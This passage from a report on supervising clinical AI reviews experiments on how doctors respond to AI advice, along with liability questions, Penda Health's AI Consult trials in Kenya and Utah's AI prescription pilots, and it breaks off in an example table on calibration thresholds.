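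Doctors coped much better with weak advice in an experiment on treating sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand. The model already gave poor advice on these cases, so the researchers did not plant errors. A doctor who always followed its recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

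They managed this even though the AI influenced their choices. Seeing the recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, doctors also tended to choose a similar plan, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressor, and these plans were often better than the one recommended. One participant reported thinking longer because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A hospital log that records only whether the doctor accepted or overrode the advice would not show that the doctor had accepted part of it and changed the rest.

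Doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated option 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. The researchers had instead expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors' judgement.

### Why explanations and warnings often fail

Explanations do not always protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, although the FDA's exemption for decision support depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) recounts a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when a model gave systematically biased predictions, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

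An explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer whether or not the answer is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. If software warns about a drug because the patient's potassium is low, the doctor can look up the result in seconds. If it highlights part of a scan, the doctor still has to decide whether that part is abnormal, which was the original task.

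General warnings have a similar weakness, because they do not identify which answers to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings helped, but its participants were 175 students judging which of two colours predominated in a picture of cells, so they could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture.

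A warning about the particular case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial similar in design to Qazi's. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped, and a traffic light will mislead physicians when the other models make the same mistake as the first.

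Clinicians might also learn from results, and Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to record how each tool's advice turned out. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that such records can mislead too. In its first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result after each decision.

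The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. With 30 patients in each group, those choices would produce about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, so the false label appeared to be true. On a scale where the correct answer for both groups was 50, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. To find the error, they would have had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. Doctors in practice would know much more about each patient, but they would also wait longer for results and rarely see 60 similar cases in a row. A hospital that keeps records of its AI's performance would therefore need someone to analyse them properly.

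The case for holding clinicians liable depends partly on whether liability makes them more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 Chinese physicians and advice from GPT-5.2. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, though chance could explain the drop. A fourth group, which got reminders about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, scored 71.7%.

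Each group had only 24 physicians, and none could be sued over a fictional patient. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that a general statement of responsibility makes doctors better at judging AI advice. A prompt when the doctor and the AI disagree may be more useful.

### Rejecting correct advice

Radiologists have also made the opposite error, rejecting advice that is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings.

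The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own. If a radiologist and the AI both identify pneumonia from the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

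The balance between the two errors varies from study to study. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted wrong output at a rate of 23.9% and distrusted correct output at a rate of 4.6%. These figures come from how physicians ranked several AI answers, not from decisions about patients.

This complicates the finding that experience protects clinicians. Experienced clinicians may be better at spotting errors, or they may pay less attention to the AI, and either would improve their results in an experiment full of planted errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced participants in a pathology study relied less on the AI, and cautioned that they may therefore make too little use of accurate advice. Time pressure drew participants' judgements closer to the AI's. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax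 detection* notes that the most junior readers gained most from AI in one study and were most easily misled in Dratsch's. But in its own data on collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so senior doctors can also lose a lot by ignoring the software.

### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read a scan without the AI before seeing its result. That order would be easier to recommend if it also made doctors more accurate. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, who had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then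 saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Before seeing it, the second group had averaged 75%. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. Seeing the AI first did significantly raise scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, by 8.9 points. Years of experience made no significant difference.

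When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the system before it replied, and its analysis then tended to follow theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. To give an independent second opinion, the software would have to analyse the case before receiving the physician's view.

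Everett and colleagues did not add errors to the AI's advice, and their AI was good, averaging 87% by itself. Anything that leads physicians to follow such an AI more will usually raise their scores. Other research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, which would matter more with a weaker tool. Whether physicians are more accurate when they decide first or see the AI's answer first may therefore depend on how good the AI is.

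### The argument for AI without a supervising physician

If doctors often reject good advice, an accurate AI might do better without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, they write, a human who steps in to correct it is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

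Two of the authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI company. Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and in OpenAI, whose model o3 is part of the evidence. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies they cite:

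- In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than physicians at taking a history. They rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of 302.
- Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
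- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

Microsoft has since made the smaller claim that its new tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

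All four comparisons are between AI and physicians working separately. The claim that physicians worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them rests mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to reject a program's advice even when it is known to be more accurate.

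John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. Emanuel replied that the essay predicts what AI will do in four years' time. Both statements appear in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*. Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes the more basic objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better performance on a measurable task does not always mean better health. He cites a trial in Kenya in which AI support improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

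Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he argues that patients often do not know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms, and that a real patient would not turn "the worst headache" of their life into "a bad headache".

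They also cited a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, and the physician who then saw the patient could read its recommendations. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and the comparison measured the quality of recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

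The sepsis experiment shows why "consistently" matters in the essay's argument. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared for some kinds of complex case. A hospital that looked only at the average would have concluded that doctors should not overrule the model, even in the cases where they were most likely to improve on its advice.

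### When a duty to supervise makes care worse

An invented calculation shows how supervision can help with a weak AI and harm with a strong one. Suppose doctors correct half of the AI's wrong recommendations and override 10% of its right ones, and each override of right advice leads to a wrong decision. For 1,000 patients:

| AI's recommendations that are right | Wrong decisions by AI alone | Errors doctors correct | Errors doctors add | Wrong decisions with supervision |
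|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 99 | 104 |

If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that doctors correct and *r* the share of right ones they override, supervision reduces errors only when:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *r*

If an AI is right 90% of the time, doctors who catch half of its errors will be more accurate than the AI alone only if they override fewer than 5.6% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%.

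In the 90% row, the AI would make 100 wrong decisions without a supervising doctor, and patients would have to bring their claims against the hospital or the maker. Supervision adds 40 wrong decisions, and the doctor may be held responsible for all 140. In 50 of these cases the doctor followed wrong advice, and in the other 90 the doctor overrode right advice, which mock jurors judged most harshly.

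Real doctors would probably override less as they came to trust a better AI. They would then add fewer errors of their own, but they might also catch fewer of the AI's. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after working routinely with AI. A doctor who approves nearly everything adds little safety and stays liable for the errors that get through, which is close to what Lawton and colleagues mean by a liability sink.

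Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians should remain accountable however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This is a good reason to keep a doctor involved in choosing a treatment with the patient, but it does not require the same doctor to recheck every scan or score. In the 70% row of the table, supervision prevents 80 wrong decisions, so a hospital could have doctors focus on the kinds of patient for whom its AI is that unreliable, but it would have to identify those patients before anyone acts on the advice.

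## Primary care consultations: what changes when the AI has a defined role

A doctor's duty to supervise AI can involve very different kinds of work. She may approve a finished treatment plan, read a list of risks before making her own plan, or get an alert only when the software detects a possible mistake. The arrangement affects how much time she needs, how likely she is to catch an error, and what others can later accuse her of missing. Much research on AI at work calls the AI a "teammate", which doesn't specify the arrangement.

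### Tools and teammates

When a doctor phones a colleague for advice, that colleague has a licence, a scope of practice (the work he or she is qualified to do), professional duties, and a regulator and employer to answer to. A colleague who gives careless advice may share the liability and can lose the licence. An AI program has no licence and an inquiry cannot hold it to account, so a doctor who works with one is the only member of the team who can answer for a mistake. The program's maker may be liable for a defect, but such claims are hard to win.

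*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about using language models in their work. The interviewees were comfortable using a model as a tool, with a person reviewing the output, making the decision and answering for it. They hesitated when they expected the model to contribute to the reasoning, because they could no longer say who was responsible for an error or how anyone would check for one. One said, "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Teams that could not settle these questions often dropped the model, even when they expected it to improve their work.

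The interviewees did find an AI teammate useful for exploratory work such as brainstorming, where every suggestion was provisional and a person clearly made the final judgement. A medical equivalent might be a doctor asking the software for other possible diagnoses before settling on one. She can easily discard a poor suggestion at that stage, but doing so is harder once the software has put a specific recommendation in the patient's record. None of the interviewees was a clinician, though, and Vishwarupe and colleagues studied how people justify their choices, not whether a clearer role reduces errors.

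### Six arrangements in simulated consultations

The Shared CAIRE project (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), run by the University of York and Bradford Teaching Hospitals, tested several AI roles with clinicians. It used hospital specialties rather than primary care, but clinicians in both settings choose treatments in conversation with patients. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians against claims, funded the project.

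The project compared six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
| **Recommendation** | Recommends a treatment based on the electronic record | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| **Information** | Shows relevant facts and risk figures, but recommends nothing | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
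| **Information and recommendation** | Shows the facts and recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
| **Interview, then sign-off** | Questions the patient and agrees a decision with them | Approves the decision, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| **Interview, then consultation** | Questions the patient and passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Reads it, sees the patient and decides with them |

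In the University of York's *Doctor Says No*, 21 clinicians, from specialty trainees to consultants, each held three consultations with actors. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean. The clinicians believed the AI was real, but the researchers had written its output beforehand, which let them plan the disagreements. In each specialty, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance in one case, contradicted it in another and oversimplified an ambiguous third.

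The clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. When risk figures were on the screen, they didn't have to remember the figures or look them up. A recommendation without reasons could add work, because some clinicians wanted to check the guidelines before trusting it. The AI's interviews with patients also took time to read, and one doctor complained of having to go "nit picking" through the conversation for the useful parts.

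Every clinician given the sign-off arrangement called the patient in, even though the AI had already agreed a decision with the patient. This arrangement should have saved the most time, but people who expect to answer for a decision evidently want to make it themselves. A clinic that bought such a system to save appointments might pay for the software and still need the appointments. Clinicians with a full waiting room might sign off more readily than these volunteers did, which would save time but leave them answerable for conversations they had not heard.

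The findings on workload and stress come from interviews. Nobody timed the work or measured stress, and each arrangement appeared in only about ten consultations, too few to rank them with confidence.

### Disagreement in front of a patient

Several clinicians said that disagreeing with the AI shook their confidence. An obstetric doctor whose AI recommended a vaginal birth, against clinical guidance, said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot". A diabetes doctor who would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise felt under pressure to start the patient on insulin. Lawton and colleagues warn of "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow advice they consider second-best, perhaps to protect themselves from blame. Unlike automation bias, this is a conscious choice.

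The insulin example may not show harm. By the white paper's key, the AI's suggestion agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed the doctor towards the better treatment. Another clinician described disagreeing as "unpleasant" even though that version of the AI made no recommendations. Discomfort is therefore a poor sign that the AI is wrong, and removing recommendations does not always prevent it. A high risk figure can also imply what to do. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals not to connect an information tool to a protocol that dictates treatment, as happened when a sepsis alert triggered a protocol that required Adam Hart to give fluids to a dialysis patient.

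Five members of a patient and public panel, none with legal training, helped to develop the scenarios and discussed who would be at fault. They recognised the double bind. If a patient came to harm after a decision on which national guidance was unclear, they expected the clinician to be blamed whether the clinician had accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion, but particularly for rejecting it. One member quoted by Lawton and colleagues said that people are always "looking to blame a person in the end, not a thing". Another said they would "lose confidence all round" if the doctor and the machine disagreed. With only five members, the panel's views cannot be taken to represent those of the public.

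All the clinicians in the simulations expected to be liable. Independent clinicians who reviewed transcripts were less sure, and named the clinician in 30 of 67 answers when asked who would be responsible if the patient came to harm. The other answers named the hospital trust, or said that it would depend on the harm or require an investigation. Doctors in other countries may have even less legal guidance. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist said every decision involving AI felt "like standing on sand" because there was no legal answer.

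Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI give clinicians information rather than recommendations until Britain reforms its product liability law. They also want hospitals to state in writing that nobody expects a clinician to defer to the AI, and to stop treating it like a senior colleague. In their earlier paper on liability sinks, they proposed a middle course in which software predicts the effect of each treatment option and the doctor and patient make the choice.

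The white paper's advice on telling patients about the AI is more debatable. In most of the simulated consultations the clinician did not mention the AI, and most of the actors did not mind. The white paper recommends leaving disclosure to the clinician's discretion, except for certain critical decisions, because it can distract from the conversation or worry the patient. But a patient who doesn't know the AI was involved will naturally direct any complaint at the doctor. A line in the notes recording that the AI was used would preserve the evidence without interrupting the consultation.

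### AI Consult: software that checks the clinician's work

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has given its AI a much narrower role. Most of its patients are treated by clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year supervised internship, and often have no specialist to consult. An early version of the software, AI Consult, gave feedback when the clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations over three months in 2024.

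*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software has worked in the background since January 2025. When the clinician finishes an entry, such as the diagnosis or a prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o analyses the notes so far and returns a colour, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

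Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a consultation in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then saw a yellow prompt to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened, heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed it. The software had only flagged a pulse reading she had already recorded, and the clinicians did the examination and diagnosis.

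Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and compares it to "having a superior". A doctor in Shared CAIRE compared the AI there to a more junior doctor. The difference matters most when clinician and software disagree, because doctors correct their juniors but need a good reason to go against a superior. A clinic that defines the AI's role in writing would have to specify whether it expects clinicians to treat the advice as a junior's or a superior's.

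Penda also had to decide when the software should alert clinicians. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and would have had to take it back. Penda also adjusted the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger one, but Penda relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history because meeting the original rule would have required far more detailed notes than its clinicians normally wrote.

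In early 2025 Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. By the panel's ratings, clinicians with the software made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

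The raters saw only the notes, and the software prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

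### The pressure to clear red alerts

In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last response on any part of the visit was red. Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the software by running it in the background and hiding its alerts. Both groups started at 35–40%. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

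The clinicians also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests they were learning from the feedback. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and rankings with much of the software's benefit, and the reduction in treatment errors did grow from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

But the ranking also pressures clinicians to comply. Like the sepsis compliance rates at American hospitals, it does not distinguish a careless override from a justified one. One clinician complained of a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Leaving that alert red was probably right, but it would have worsened the clinician's ranking.

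Independent physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the AI's final response on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. A red alert was therefore a good reason to look again, but in more than half of the red visits the physicians saw no such error. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. A clinic that aimed for no red final responses would be asking its staff to change many decisions that the physicians considered acceptable.

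### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

A smaller but more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time the officers had no extra incentives to follow the advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis, an emergency referral and death.

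Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could lead readers to think treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

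The quality of the notes improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the AI. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups. In the earlier study, clinicians took 16.4 minutes with the software and 13.0 without it.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

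That last figure is much higher than the share of clinicians who rejected the advice. Even if the experts judged every outright rejection unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 responses they judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least partly. Taking part of the advice, which helped doctors in the sepsis treatment experiment, would not have protected these clinicians from expert criticism. But the experts could see the AI's advice when they judged the responses, which may have made departures from it look worse.

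Penda has about 1,000 visits a day. If 35% of them produced one red alert each, a 4.2% rate of unsafe advice would mean unsafe advice for about 15 patients a day. Their safety would depend on a clinician who felt free to reject it. The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But clinicians would then see bad advice less often and have less practice in rejecting it.

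The clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions throughout. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the software was outside its remit, so no regulator oversaw it, although the clinical officers answered to a professional body.

AI Consult and Shared CAIRE differ in too many other ways to show that AI Consult works better than the systems in Shared CAIRE because of its narrow role. Penda's clinicians had less training and fewer colleagues to ask, and they used a working system with real patients. Nobody has yet compared the same software in different roles and measured what happened to patients. The Kenyan results do show that a background checker can improve recorded decisions, and that how a clinic manages the alerts affects the result.

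### A role description for one consultation

Suppose a family doctor sees a man with a chest infection who keeps vomiting. She prescribes an antibiotic by injection, and the software shows a red alert because the guideline recommends tablets. Her clinic could have written the following rules in advance:

| Question | The clinic's rule |
|---|---|
| **What may the AI do?** | It may compare the notes, test results and prescriptions with the guidelines and flag a concern with its reason. It may not change the record, place an order or advise the patient. |
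| **When does it do this?** | After the doctor enters a decision and before she explains the plan to the patient. |
| **Who checks what?** | The doctor checks the facts behind each red alert against the patient in front of her. A green result does not count as approval of her decision. |
| **Who settles a conflict?** | The doctor, unless the alert concerns a danger on the clinic's short list, such as low oxygen or a serious drug allergy. A named senior clinician then decides, by phone if necessary. |
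| **What goes in the record?** | The alert and its reason, the software version, whether and when the alert appeared on the screen, and the doctor's response with a one-line explanation. |
| **Who monitors the tool?** | A named safety lead reviews a sample of followed and overridden alerts every week, and can change the thresholds or switch the tool off. |

The doctor reads the alert, confirms that the man cannot keep tablets down, and writes "vomiting, needs injection". Injections are not on the short list, so she can proceed without calling anyone. At the weekly review, the safety lead counts her decision as a justified override and asks the supplier to make the software account for vomiting. The clinic does not add the alert to a personal score.

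If the alert had concerned low oxygen, she would have measured it again. If she still disagreed with the alert, she would have called the senior clinician and given oxygen in the meantime if that was safe. Giving oxygen protects the patient while the two doctors talk, and the call means the decision no longer rests on her alone. The rule only works if a senior clinician can be reached, so a small clinic might have to share one with other clinics.

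The rules also need to cover advice outside the doctor's expertise. Lawton and colleagues say clinicians should not use AI there at all and should ask a human colleague. Applied strictly, that would remove much of the value of AI Consult, which is meant to catch what a generalist might miss. Njeri's response suggests a better rule. She used the prompt as a reason to examine the child and refer him, and did not attempt to treat his heart on the software's advice.

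### The objection that written roles only document the blame

A sceptical doctor could say that these rules merely give a patient's lawyer a list of things the doctor failed to do. The log would show every alert she overrode, and her hurried one-line explanation might seem inadequate in court. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an agreement that left final authority with the clinic helped the company defeat the negligence claim. A hospital could protect itself in the same way by writing only that the clinician is responsible for every decision.

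The objection is right about role descriptions that give duties only to the clinician. One way to test a description is to ask, for each rule, who would be at fault if nobody carried it out. In the example, the doctor would be at fault if she ignored a red alert. The clinic would be at fault if the alert never reached her screen, if no senior clinician was available, or if the safety lead knew the software mishandled vomiting patients and did nothing. A patient's lawyer could then look for the failure in the clinic's records as well as the doctor's notes.

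A death early in the 2025 Penda study shows why records should include what the clinician saw. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The child died. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. A log of the alerts alone would make it look as if the clinician had ignored repeated warnings, even though a log of what appeared on the screen might have shown that the warnings never arrived.

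The clinic must also give doctors enough time to check alerts. If checking added 3.4 minutes to each visit, the difference found in the 2025 study, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need another 68 minutes. The later trial found no such increase, so the extra time needed may be much smaller. But if a clinic requires the checks without allowing time for them, its doctors will skip them.

Even a fair role description has limited legal force. It could help show what a careful doctor at that clinic would do, but it does not bind a court. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had followed a more careful reading procedure, but no study has tested whether a role description would change a verdict. The description also cannot make the software company pay, because the company has not agreed to it. Lawton and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to think carefully before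 buying software that makes recommendations unless product liability law covers the harm or the company agrees in the contract to share the loss.

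## AI prescribing: showing uncertainty so that clinicians can act on it

A clinic can decide who checks an AI's advice, but a doctor with a full list of patients can't check all of it equally carefully. She would know where to look if the software showed how uncertain its advice was for each patient, why, and what she could do about it. Such legible uncertainty matters most when AI prescribes without a doctor, because the software's estimate of its own reliability may then determine whether a doctor sees the case at all.

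### Two pilots in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients verify their identity, photograph the old label or the bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

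Doctors supervise less as the pilot goes on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires them to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reaches the pharmacy. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

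Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

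Utah waived its own rules for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, but the pilot continued.

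Results so far are limited. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data the company gave the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there was a safety concern and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. An error rate can't be calculated from this figure because the number of renewals reviewed is missing.

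Even if an AI made no errors in its first few hundred patients, it could still make many later. When nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which is 3% after Nolla's first 100 patients and 1.2% after Doctronic's first 250. Both figures are also averages across patients, and a patient with failing kidneys needs to know how reliable the AI is for people like her.

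### Calibration, thresholds and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the renewals to which it gives 90% confidence turn out to be right. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that language models in particular are overconfident.

With a calibrated model, a clinic can set a confidence threshold. The AI acts on requests above it and abstains on those below it, handing them to a clinician. In an invented example, a renewal service receives 1,000 requests, and 800 pass the threshold with an average stated confidence of 98%:

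| | Model is calibrated | True accuracy is 93% |
|---|---|---|
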